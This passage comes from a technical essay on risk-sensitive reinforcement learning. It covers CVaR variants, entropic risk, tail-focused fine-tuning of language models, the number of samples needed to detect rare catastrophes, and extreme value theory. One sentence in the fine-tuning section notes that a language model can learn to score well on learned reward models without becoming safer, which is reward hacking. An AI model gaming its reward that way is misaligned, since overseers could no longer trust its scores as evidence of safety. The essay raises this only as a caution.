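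Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot is penalised 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in a direction it didn't choose. One run of the algorithm covers every α, because it solves the problem for every remaining target. They extracted policies for values of α from 0.01 to 1 and ran each 10,000 times. At small α, the policies had a higher CVaR than the policy that maximises the mean, and the robot entered fewer craters. The robot switched from the short route to a longer, safer one at an α of 0.5 to 0.6. The Q-learning version also gave its least consistent results in this range.

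The method has to round the running total to a grid, and its bound on the resulting error grows as 1/α. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and rewards no larger than 1 in size, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would require about two million grid values. The experiment used 5,000. The guarantee covers the least favourable case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but very small values of α clearly require a lot of computation.

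### Changing the plan halfway

A plan that is best under the static criterion can later look wrong to the same agent. Gagne and Dayan describe a chain in which each step gives +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Suppose there are two steps, no discounting, and α = 0.1, and that after the first step the agent can take a reward of −0.5 to skip the second.

Judged from the start, the worst tenth of runs are those that begin with a loss. If the agent plays on after a loss, it ends at 0 nine times out of ten and at −2 otherwise, for an average of −0.2. If it pays, it ends at −1.5, so the best plan is to play on. But if the loss happens and the agent applies the criterion afresh to what remains, it pays, because the second step alone has a CVaR of −1, which is worse than paying 0.5. Abandoning the plan lowers the agent's CVaR, judged from the start, from −0.2 to −1.5. Theorists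 call this reversal time inconsistency.

One remedy is to hold the agent to its original plan, which Gagne and Dayan call precommitted CVaR. This amounts to adjusting α during the run. After a loss in the example, every outcome still possible is in the worst tenth, so α rises to 1 and the agent maximises the mean. After good luck, α falls. In another of their examples, each step carries a 5% risk of death, and an agent that starts with α = 0.3 has an α of 0.26 after surviving one step and 0.22 after two. The agent thus becomes more cautious when it is ahead, whereas gamblers who are ahead often take more risks because they feel they are playing with the house's money.

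### One tail at every step

The other remedy is the iterated criterion, which puts CVaR where the ordinary Bellman equation has an average:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ CVaRα[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, CVaR applies to the randomness in the next state s′. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that with α = 0.5, the value is the expected return if the worst half of transitions occurs at every step. For a broad family of iterated criteria that includes this one, the best policy depends only on the current state, a fact that Mortensen and Talebi (2026) use in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. The agent needs no running total and never has a reason to change its plan. In the two-step example, it plans from the start to give up 0.5 after the first step whatever happens, and it does so.

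The drawback is that caution compounds with each step. The table shows the value of the same chain when the agent can't give up reward to skip a step, again with α = 0.1.

| Steps | Mean | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 10 | 8 | 4.3 | −10 |

An agent offered a certain −1 in place of two steps would take the steps under the static criterion and the certain loss under the iterated one. Over ten steps, the static value rises because losses rarely accumulate. The iterated value is the worst case, ten losses in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Gagne and Dayan show that the iterated value of this chain falls with every added step whenever α is below 0.2.

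Iterated CVaR can be less conservative than static CVaR, although researchers often describe it as the more conservative choice. Suppose each step ends the run in failure with probability 0.05, and an agent earns 1 if it survives every step and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, failures make up half of the worst tenth of one-step runs, so a single step is worth 0.5 under both criteria. For two steps, the iterated value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The static value is only 0.025, because the agent fails in 9.75% of all runs, which almost fills the worst tenth. An agent maximizing static CVaR would therefore accept a certain return of 0.1 instead of the two steps, while an agent maximizing iterated CVaR would refuse it.

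In the first example, a very low return requires repeated losses, and the iterated criterion exaggerates how likely those are. In the second, one failure is enough, and the static criterion adds up the chances of it over all the steps. Many catastrophes are of the second kind, such as a crash that could happen at any moment, and for these the iterated criterion isn't necessarily the safer one at the same α.

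Gagne and Dayan also compared the criteria on a grid with a lava pit along the bottom row. The iterated agent went straight up to the top before crossing, while the precommitted agent took a riskier route at first and then kept further away from the pit. However, Gagne and Dayan's rule for adjusting α comes from a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues. Godbout and Durand, among others, have since shown that this method doesn't reliably find the best static policy. The precommitted route may therefore not be quite the best one, but this doesn't affect the calculations for the chains, where the agent has no choices to make.

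In *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Su (2025) calls iterated CVaR an inaccurate and hard-to-interpret approximation of static CVaR. That seems fair if the designer cares about the return of the whole run. But iterated CVaR is a reasonable choice when an agent must not enter a risky state at any point, however well the run has gone so far.

### Learning the distribution of returns

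Anyone who knows the distribution of a policy's returns can compute its VaR or CVaR directly. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare and colleagues developed to improve learning, estimates that distribution from experience.

A common version stores N estimates for each state and action, one for each of N evenly spaced quantiles. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) gives the training rule. For the quantile at fraction q, the error has a weight of q if the new target is above the estimate and 1 − q if it is below. For q = 0.01, a target below the estimate gets 99 times the weight of one above it, so the estimate settles where about 1% of targets are below it. The average of the lowest αN estimates approximates CVaR.

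The number of quantiles limits which disasters the agent can represent. The quantile fractions are (n − 0.5)/N for n from 1 to N, so with 200 quantiles the lowest is 0.0025. All 200 estimates for B and C then settle at 10, so neither disaster appears in the learned distribution, even after unlimited experience. With 1,000 quantiles, B has one estimate at −100, and the lowest ten average −1, which is the correct value.

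The obvious way to use the distribution is to pick, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. Dabney and colleagues introduced this kind of risk-sensitive action selection in 2018, but *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that they left the properties of the resulting policies open. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that these methods optimise neither the static nor the iterated criterion.

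Both failures occur in Gagne and Dayan's chain. Given a choice between a certain return of −1 and taking two steps, the agent computes a CVaR of −0.2 for the steps and takes them, though their iterated value is −2. When it can give up 0.5 to skip the second step, it does so after a loss, which lowers its static value from −0.2 to −1.5. In both cases, the agent errs by applying the same α to whatever remains of the run, even if its estimates are perfect.

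Augmenting the state again solves the problem for the static criterion. Ávila Pires and colleagues' method, which combines learned distributions with the agent's stock, can optimise static CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* covers the broader class of static spectral risk measures, which average all the quantiles with weights that are largest for the worst ones. CVaR is the special case that weights the worst fraction α equally and ignores the rest.

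### Entropic measures

The mean and the minimum give the same result whether the agent applies them once or at every step. Without discounting, the entropic risk measure does too:

ERMβ(G) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)]

The parameter β sets how cautious the entropic risk measure is. The measure approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst case as β grows. It ranks policies exactly as exponential utility does, the criterion that Coraluppi and Marcus argued against. Entropic risk can be computed step by step, so an agent can plan for it without keeping a running total of its rewards and without later departing from its plan. Su notes that no other measure that depends only on the distribution of returns has this property, apart from limits such as the mean. With discounting, β in effect shrinks by the factor γ at each step, so the agent becomes less cautious about later losses.

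Entropic risk is very sensitive to the depth of a loss. With β = 0.1, the values are 8 for A, −31.1 for B and 9.87 for C, so the disaster in B largely determines its value, while the one in C barely changes it. The right β also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by ten requires dividing β by ten.

Without discounting, the entropic risk can be infinitely negative. For the door that opens half the time, with a reward of −1 per attempt, it is −3.1 at β = 0.5 but −∞ at any β above 0.69.

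Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces β with a fraction α and always stays finite under the assumptions of Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*:

EVaRα(G) = sup over β > 0 of { ERMβ(G) + (ln α)/β }

Su and colleagues describe EVaR as a close approximation of CVaR at the same α, but at the junction it is far more pessimistic. With α = 0.01, EVaR is about −72 for B and −6.3 for C, while CVaR is −1 for B and 6 for C. A designer who switches between them shouldn't keep the same α.

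Their paper gives the first versions of Q-learning for both entropic measures without discounting. The algorithm solves the entropic problem for a list of values of β and keeps the policy with the highest EVaR. Each update changes the old entry by η(1 − exp(−βz)), where η is the learning rate and z is the target minus the old entry. When z is large and negative, even a small η can produce a very large correction. If B's entry is 10 and the robot crashes, ordinary Q-learning with η = 0.1 lowers the entry to −1. With β = 0.1, the entropic update would lower it to about −5,977. The convergence proof therefore requires limits on z and a more careful choice of η.

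Su and colleagues tested the algorithm with α = 0.2 on a gambling problem and on a cliff grid where each move went as intended with probability 0.91. After around 20,000 samples in both, the learned EVaR matched the value from a method that knows the transition probabilities. Both problems were small and used a table of values, and they leave neural networks to later work.

### Fine-tuning language models for the tail

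Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, trained on human preferences, scores the language model's responses, and the language model learns to raise its average score. A model with a high average can still produce rare but very harmful responses, so several groups have instead tried tail objectives, which focus on the worst outcomes.

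In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) first train the model on every response in each batch, then gradually narrow the training to the lowest-scoring ones. They start with the whole batch because a model trained only on its failures has no good responses to learn from. In one task, GPT-2 completed film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, its average sentiment score was −0.44 with this method, against −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. With the larger GPT-J, the sentiment scores were −1.11 with this method and −1.51 after ordinary RLHF, in a single training run.

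These results are evidence that the method helps with hard prompts, but they don't measure the model's worst responses. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged over all responses to the hardest prompts, and that average could be good even if the model occasionally gave a terrible response.

Liu and colleagues do measure that tail. They score many responses to each prompt, compute the CVaR for that prompt and average over prompts. They also train a single model that takes α as an input, so users can change how cautious it is without retraining. The table gives their results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on completing film reviews positively and on avoiding harmful responses. Higher scores are better, and the rows with a fixed α use Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

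| Training | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.57 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On the reviews, training with α = 0.9, which is close to maximising the mean, made the worst fifth of responses worse than before any training. Tail objectives are meant to address this danger, although the result varied considerably between the five training runs (standard deviation 0.25). Training with α = 0.1 improved the worst fifth but gave up some quality elsewhere. On the harm task, by contrast, training for the worst tenth gave better results in both columns. A separate language model rated the adjustable model about the same as models trained for each α.

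This is a sound comparison of training objectives, but it provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. With α = 0.1, a response that occurs once in 1,000 tries counts at most as if it occurred once in 100. Because the method averages over prompts in the ordinary way, a prompt that appears once in 1,000 and always draws a harmful response gets no extra weight. Chaudhary and colleagues select from the whole batch, which would give it some. The scores also come from learned models, and a language model can learn to score well on them without becoming safer.

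Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to avoid choosing a single α by comparing the model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. If every quantile of the model's scores is at or below the reference's, the model is at least as good at every α and every cutoff. They report that their method's responses were about as helpful as those from RLHF with a limit on the average harm score, and less harmful, including on test prompts unlike the training data.

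Their training constraint is weaker than this ideal, though. It adds up the improvements over all quantiles and requires the total to reach a set amount, but it leaves out quantiles that got worse. If the required amount is 0.9, a model can meet it by lowering the cost of 99% of its responses by 1 while raising the cost of the worst 1% by 50. Chittepu and colleagues also allow unequal weights on the quantiles. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would rule out this example, but the designer would then be choosing an α again.

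## How much experience a rare catastrophe requires

The comparisons so far treat route B's crash probability, 0.001, as known. Someone who doesn't know it has to estimate it from runs, nearly all of which end without a crash. A thousand runs on B contain one crash on average, but the probability that they contain none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash needs 2,995 runs.

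If an event has probability p in each run, the probability that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be at most 0.05, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is close to −p when p is small, so n must be at least about 3/p.

| Probability of the event | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
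| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more runs, but an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs a policy n times and sees no failure. A policy with failure rate p produces this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 0.05 once p exceeds about 3/n, so the tester can rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 0.00299. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs, or 57 years for one robot if each run lasts ten minutes.

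Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has come to harm yet. The standard formula for a confidence interval doesn't work when no failures have been observed, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. It computes the margin of error from the observed failure rate, so zero failures give a margin of zero.

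The 95% describes the test, not the particular policy that passed it. A policy that fails on average three times in a thousand runs still has a one in twenty chance of passing a 1,000-run test. If a developer trains and tests twenty such policies, on average one will pass by luck. The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout the test. An agent that is still learning changes its policy, so its early clean runs are weak evidence about its final policy.

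One failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A test with one failure therefore needs about 4.7 million runs to support a limit of one in a million.

The more often people will use the policy, the lower the limit has to be. Suppose the robot will make m deliveries in use, and the designer wants at most a 5% chance of any crash among them. The failure rate then has to be below about 0.051/m. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 58m test deliveries without a crash, which is 58 times as many deliveries as the robot will make in use.

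Ranking two risky options takes longer than detecting either risk. B fails half as often as C, but a tester who runs both equally often and picks the one with fewer failures needs roughly 8,000 runs of each to pick B with 95% probability.

### Dropping an action after its first failure

A learning agent doesn't always need to estimate a failure rate. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study an agent that chooses repeatedly among several actions, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. If the designer tolerates no damage, the agent can drop an action for good the first time it causes any. It never drops a safe action, and it tries an action with damage probability μ 1/μ times on average. At the junction, that means an average of 1,000 tries of B and 500 of C, for a total of 1,500 trips, the same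 number that Q̂-learning needed.

The agent takes longer to find all the unsafe actions if it also spends time on safe ones. Suppose it picks at random among the k actions it hasn't dropped, starting with K, of which M are unsafe, and that every unsafe action causes damage with probability at least μ_low. Castellano and colleagues prove that the average time is at most

(M + (K − M) ln(M + 1)) / μ_low

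For the three routes, the limit is 3,099 trips, and a direct calculation gives 2,667. With 95% confidence, about 12,400 trips are enough.

Tolerating some damage makes unacceptable actions harder to identify, because one failure is no longer enough to rule an action out. Suppose the designer accepts a route that fails once in 2,000 trips but not one that fails more than once in 1,000. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, in which the agent adds up the evidence after every trip and drops the route when the total is high enough. If the designer allows a 5% chance of dropping an acceptable route, the agent needs more than 15,000 trips on average to drop a route that fails just over once in 1,000 trips. With zero tolerance, it would drop that route after about 1,000 trips.

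### Why a minimum over observed outcomes is optimistic

Most problems have many steps, and the agent may have to reach a dangerous state before it can learn about the danger. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) analyses how quickly an agent can learn to maximise its worst-case return in such a problem, a setting called Worst Path RL. Each run lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent knows the rewards but not the transitions.

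Their algorithm, MaxWP, keeps a record of which next states have followed each action in each state. Before every run, it works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + min V̂(s′)

where the minimum is over the next states s′ in the record, and V̂(s′) is the highest Q̂ value available in s′ at the following step. The agent then plays one run, always taking the action with the highest Q̂, and adds any new transitions to the record. An action that it has never tried starts at the highest possible value, as in Q̂-learning.

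These estimates can be too high but never too low, because the recorded next states are a subset of the possible ones, and the minimum over a subset is at least as high as the minimum over the full set. No error arises at the last step, since there is no later value to estimate. At the step before, the record may lack a bad next state, which can only raise the estimate. Any overestimate then carries back to earlier steps. As the record grows, the estimates can only fall or stay the same.

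A cautious criterion therefore produces overconfident estimates. After 1,000 clean runs on B, the estimated mean return is 10, which is only 0.11 too high. The estimated worst-case return is also 10, which is 110 too high. Missing such a rare event barely changes the estimated mean, but the worst-case estimate depends entirely on whether the data include the event.

MaxWP uses this optimism to explore. If an action looks better than it is, the agent keeps choosing it until it encounters the missing next state and lowers its estimate. If the estimates are already correct, the agent is already taking the best action. MaxWP needs a sufficiently complete record of which states can follow each action from a given state, but it doesn't need random exploration or probability estimates. The drawback is that the agent prefers a dangerous action until it discovers the danger.

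### The cost of learning the worst case

Du and colleagues measure the cost of learning by the regret. For each run, they take the worst-case return of the best policy and subtract the worst-case return of the policy that the agent used. They then add up these differences over all K runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, MaxWP's regret is at most a constant times

Σ H / (v(s, a) × p(s, a)) × ln(m/δ)

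The sum is over all m state-action pairs (s, a). The factor v(s, a) is the smallest nonzero probability, across all policies, that a run includes the pair. The factor p(s, a) is the smallest nonzero probability of any transition from the pair.

The bound doesn't depend on K, so the regret eventually stops growing, however long the agent continues. Once the agent has seen every transition that matters, its worst-case values are exact and it makes no more mistakes. An agent that learns averages, by contrast, keeps refining its probability estimates but never gets them exactly right.

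A constant number of runs can still be large. Suppose the robot reaches the junction in one run out of ten, and the crash on B still has probability 0.001. An agent that always takes B when it can then needs 1/(v × p) = 1/(0.1 × 0.001) = 10,000 runs on average to encounter the crash, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it.

Regret on this scale can also be high after few disasters. At the junction, every trip on B adds 108 to the regret, even if the trip goes well, because B's worst case is −100 and A's is 8. Every trip on C adds 18. An agent that tries B 1,000 times and C 500 times has a regret of 117,000, but it has suffered two disasters. Its actual returns over those trips average about 9.9, more than it would have got from A.

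No algorithm can do much better in general. Du and colleagues prove this with a chain of states. The agent moves from each state to the next with probability q and otherwise ends up somewhere harmless, though at the first state it may also enter a poor state directly. In the last state, the agent chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 0.8 per step. The other usually does too, but with probability q it leads to 0.2 per step for the rest of the run.

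Until the agent has observed that bad transition, the two actions look the same. If it settles on one of them before then, it will keep choosing the wrong action in the version of the problem where the two are swapped. Any algorithm whose average regret per run shrinks towards zero on every problem must therefore observe the bad transition at least once, which takes 1/(v × p) runs on average. Both the lower and upper bounds contain these two factors, but the lower bound includes only the pair that requires the most runs, while the upper bound adds up a term for every pair.

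The chain also shows that a catastrophe can be very rare even when no single transition is. With six states and q = 0.1, every transition has a probability of at least 0.1, but the agent reaches the last state only once in 100,000 runs and needs about a million runs to see the bad transition. An engineer who checks each component for one-in-a-million faults would therefore find none.

The upper bound can be too pessimistic when the rarest transition is harmless. If an action leads to a windfall once in a billion tries, p(s, a) is one in a billion and the bound is very large, even though the agent can find the worst-case value without seeing the windfall.

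### What iterated CVaR requires

Iterated CVaR averages over the worst fraction α of next states at every step, so it depends on their probabilities. The agent has to estimate these and may guess too high or too low. Du and colleagues' algorithm for iterated CVaR adds a bonus to each value estimate to keep it optimistic. After n visits to a state-action pair, the bonus is roughly H/(α√n), where H is the episode length, ignoring a logarithmic factor. At α = 0.01, the bonus is 100 times as large as it would be for the mean, so the agent needs 10,000 times as many visits to shrink it to the same size.

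Their bound on the number of runs needed to find a policy within ε of the best is, again up to logarithmic factors,

min(1/w, 1/α^(H−1)) × H³Sm/(ε²α²)

S is the number of states, and w is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state. The first factor arises because the criterion gives extra weight to bad outcomes at each step, so states the agent almost never visits can determine the value. For α = 0.1 and runs of ten steps, 1/α^(H−1) is a billion. If the agent reaches every state with probability at least 0.001, 1/w is at most 1,000, and this smaller number applies. The regret over K runs grows in proportion to √K, multiplied by 1/α and the square root of the first factor.

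Du and colleagues use another chain of states to show that this factor is unavoidable. The agent continues from each state to the next with probability μ. The states on the chain earn no reward, so continuing is the worst outcome at every step, and because μ is larger than α, the worst fraction α of outcomes consists entirely of continuing. The value at the start therefore depends only on the agent's action in the last state, however rarely the agent gets there.

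Suppose a run has 20 steps, the chain has six states, μ is 0.2 and α is 0.1. In the last state, each action leads to either a poor outcome of 0.2 per step or a good outcome of 0.8 per step. The probability of the poor outcome is 0.10 for one action and 0.09 for the other. Choosing the better action raises the iterated value at the start from 2.8 to 3.64, but it raises the mean return by less than 0.0001, so an agent maximising the mean could safely ignore the choice. Telling 9% from 10% with 95% confidence takes about 4,700 tries of each action. Because the agent reaches the last state only once in 3,125 runs, this requires about 29 million runs.

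In simulations with 10,000 runs, the algorithm for iterated CVaR had much less regret than one that maximises the mean and one that uses exponential utility. But regret was measured by iterated CVaR, which only the first algorithm was designed to maximise. The simulations are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because the cautious action had a bad outcome with probability 0.001, and with α = 0.05, an algorithm that missed that outcome would have estimated the action's one-step value as 0.4 instead of 0.392.

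A simulator that can start in any state removes the problem of reaching the dangerous ones. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, show that about m/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) samples are then enough for a discounted problem, with no factor for hard-to-reach states. Their lower bound grows as 1/α for small α, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 100 at α = 0.01. It isn't known which is closer to the number of samples actually needed.

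### Knowing when to stop

MaxWP eventually settles on the best policy, but it has no rule for when to stop. Du and colleagues left finding a stopping rule for worst-case learning as an open problem, explaining that they couldn't construct confidence intervals for a minimum and so couldn't determine when the estimated policy was accurate enough. They do have a stopping rule for iterated CVaR, in which the agent computes an optimistic and a pessimistic value and stops when the possible error is below ε.

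The difference is how much an unseen event can matter. Suppose route A seems to always return 8 but can crash and return −100. The table shows its true value for several crash probabilities.

| Probability of the hidden crash | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.000000001 | 8.00 | 8.00 | −100 |
| 0.000001 | 8.00 | 7.99 | −100 |
| 0.001 | 7.89 | −2.80 | −100 |

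After enough runs without a crash, the agent can conclude that any remaining crash is too rare to change the mean or the CVaR by more than ε. It can never conclude this about the worst case, because a possible crash lowers it by 108 however rare the crash is. If the risk parameter is fixed and returns are bounded, a rare enough crash also has little effect on entropic risk. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) gives a stopping rule for entropic risk, but the bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the risk parameter, so the rule becomes impractical as the criterion approaches the worst case.

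Later work does supply a stopping point for worst-case learning, but only with an extra assumption. Deng and colleagues assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the agent samples each state-action pair

(2/p_min) × (1 + 2 ln(m/δ))

times in a simulator, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has seen every possible next state and can compute the best policy exactly. For the three routes, with p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 18,400 samples per route. The bound is loose, since about 3,050 per route would do. Their lower bound is about 2,300, so the number of samples has to grow as 1/p_min whatever the algorithm. An agent that knows p_min can stop at this point. For an agent that doesn't, the formula has no numerical value.

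Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove that some such assumption is necessary for a closely related task, checking from samples that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. In their example, an agent waiting in one state moves to the target with a tiny probability ε at each step. Until it first moves, its experience is the same as if the target were unreachable. The number of samples needed grows without limit as ε shrinks, so it can't be bounded using only the size of the problem and the desired confidence.

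In their example the hidden transition is a good one, but the argument works equally well for a crash. Suppose we declare a route safe after N runs without a crash. A route that crashes with probability 1/(20N) per run passes this test 95% of the time, and increasing N only changes which routes the test gets wrong. At the junction, even an agent that has crashed on B and C can't be certain that A is better, because A might have a worse crash that happens once in a billion trips.

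*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) calls a known p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings. It is reasonable for a computer program whose random choices are visible in its code, but it is a strong assumption for a physical robot, because it rules out any event rarer than p_min, and rare events are what the designer is worried about. If the designer assumes 0.001 and the true crash probability is 0.0001, then 3,050 runs on the route miss the crash with probability 0.74, and the agent stops and wrongly concludes that a crash is impossible.

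### Learning only from the catastrophe itself

In all these results on worst-case learning, as in Q̂-learning, the agent finds out about a catastrophic transition by experiencing it. Under the lower bound from Du and colleagues, an agent that never sees the bad transition can't reliably choose the right action. Castellano and colleagues likewise accept that an agent without a model can't avoid damage during training. One crash per dangerous action may be acceptable for a cheap robot in an empty warehouse, but a guarantee that the agent will behave well afterwards has little value if the crash kills someone or destroys the only robot.

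An agent that knows p_min can work out how many runs without a catastrophe are enough to judge an action safe, but it still has to experience a catastrophe to discover that an action is unsafe.

With a complete list of the possible transitions, the designer could compute the best policy before the first run, so the agent would not need to experience catastrophes to learn to avoid them. But omitting a catastrophe from the list has the same effect as never having observed it. A simulator lets the agent learn from simulated crashes instead of real ones, provided that it reproduces the crashes that matter.

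An agent would have fewer accidents if it could recognise warning states. Castellano and colleagues' method for multi-step problems marks an action as unsafe if it can lead to a state in which every action is unsafe. Once the agent has identified such a state, a single transition into it is enough to rule out the action that led there, whether or not damage follows. If the designer can label these states in advance, the agent may be able to learn from near misses alone, but only if it can still get out of them or someone can stop the run in time.

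The designer may also know one safe policy from the start. If route A is known to always return 8 and the cutoff is 0, the robot can avoid catastrophe by taking A on every run. But it then gives up the higher average return of B and C and never learns whether either of them is dangerous.

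## Training and testing when catastrophes are too rare to sample

A tester needs about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing route B's crash, and many catastrophes are far rarer. Designers who can't run enough trips need information from outside the observed runs. They can assume that large losses follow a known curve, raise the accident rate in a simulator, learn from the failures of weaker agents, or ask a person to recognise danger.

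### Extrapolating from ordinary bad runs

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a random quantity. It can estimate the probability of a loss larger than any in the data if the tail of the distribution has a regular shape.

Let the loss of a run be its return with the sign reversed, so that a return of −100 is a loss of 100. The analyst picks a threshold u that a fair number of losses exceed and records the excess, y, of each of those losses over u. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the excesses over a high enough threshold nearly follow a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide class of loss distributions:

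Pr(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve. A larger shape ξ makes it fall more slowly, so very large losses are more probable. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). Multiplying the probability from the formula by the fraction of runs with losses above u gives the shortfall probability, even if no run has yet fallen below the cutoff.

The fitted curve also gives CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of runs. If a fraction p of runs exceeds u, and p is larger than α, the average loss is

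u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((p/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ]

For example, suppose 200 of 2,000 runs lose more than 5, and the fit gives σ = 2 and ξ = 0.4. The estimated average loss over the worst 0.2% of runs is then about 40. A direct average would use only the four worst runs, whereas the fit uses all 200. But the estimate depends heavily on ξ, and would fall to about 22 if ξ were 0.2 and σ stayed the same.

The choice of threshold also matters, because a high threshold leaves too few excesses to fit, while the theorem may not hold at a low one.

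Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used this estimate to train agents with a policy gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that improves the objective. The method simulates a batch of runs, fits the tail and computes the CVaR. It then changes each parameter slightly and repeats the calculation with the same random numbers and threshold to find which way the CVaR moves. The program tries 20 thresholds and uses a statistical test to check how well the curve fits. If no threshold is satisfactory, it uses the direct average of the worst runs instead.

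In the first test, the policy had one parameter and the losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, which favoured the extreme value method because it assumes that distribution. With 2,000 runs per step and α = 0.002, the extreme value method found the best parameter faster than the direct average did, and its lead grew with ξ.

In the second test, a bank had sold a stock option and had to decide what share of one kind of risk to offset by buying other options. The best share was about 0.60, estimated from a million simulated price paths. The extreme value method had clearly lower errors than the direct average, especially with 1,000 paths per step, where the worst thousandth is a single path. Neither method converged exactly to the best share, because both are biased in small samples.

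Changing one parameter at a time is impractical for a neural network with thousands of them. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (October 2026), Pérez Mendoza and Godin avoided this problem by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the CVaR formula with respect to all the parameters at once. They trained networks to hedge an option that pays out only if the stock rises by more than 40% in three months, which in their simulation usually requires a sudden jump in price. The table compares hedging losses in all simulated markets with those in the extreme markets, where the option's payout was in the top 0.1%.

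| Hedging loss | Direct CVaR training | Extreme value training |
|---|---|---|
| All markets, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All markets, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme markets, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme markets, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme markets, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The difference in extreme markets is large, and it remained when Pérez Mendoza and Godin cut the number of training paths from 400,000 to 50,000. But in a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods reached about the same CVaR after 20 of the 50 rounds of training, though extreme value training got there faster and more steadily. It therefore seems to have produced policies that perform better in extreme markets without clearly improving the objective that both methods were minimising. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equally large fall in overall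 risk.

### When the catastrophe is a separate event

Extrapolation assumes that the catastrophe belongs to the same tail as the bad runs already observed. This assumption fails on Route B, where every ordinary trip returns exactly 10, so there is no tail to fit before the first crash.

Adding some variation to the returns makes the problem worse, because the method then produces a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose ordinary trips on B have returns that vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a tester makes 1,000 trips without a crash. If the threshold is a return of 9, about 159 trips fall below it. The curve fitted to them gives an average return of about 6.8 for the worst thousandth of trips. That is nearly right for ordinary trips, but the true average is −100 because the worst thousandth consists of crashes. The test of fit doesn't reveal the error because the curve fits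 the data.

Having one crash in the sample doesn't fix the estimate. If the tester matches the mean and variance of the excesses, ξ rises to 0.49 and the average for the worst thousandth becomes about −19. The same curve implies that one trip in a million returns less than about −430, although no return can be below −100. The test of fit might reject this curve, but the program would then use the direct average from a sample with only one crash.

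A separate event is less of a problem once the data contain many examples of it. In Pérez Mendoza and Godin's simulation, about one price path in 40 has a jump, so even their smallest training set contains about 1,200 jumps of different sizes. Extrapolation can then estimate how bad a very large jump would be, but it can't reveal a kind of accident that has never happened. Before relying on it, a designer should ask whether the worst runs so far have the same cause as the feared catastrophe. Runs with slightly late braking can help estimate the harm from braking much too late, but a broken axle has a different cause from the delays on a slightly slow trip.
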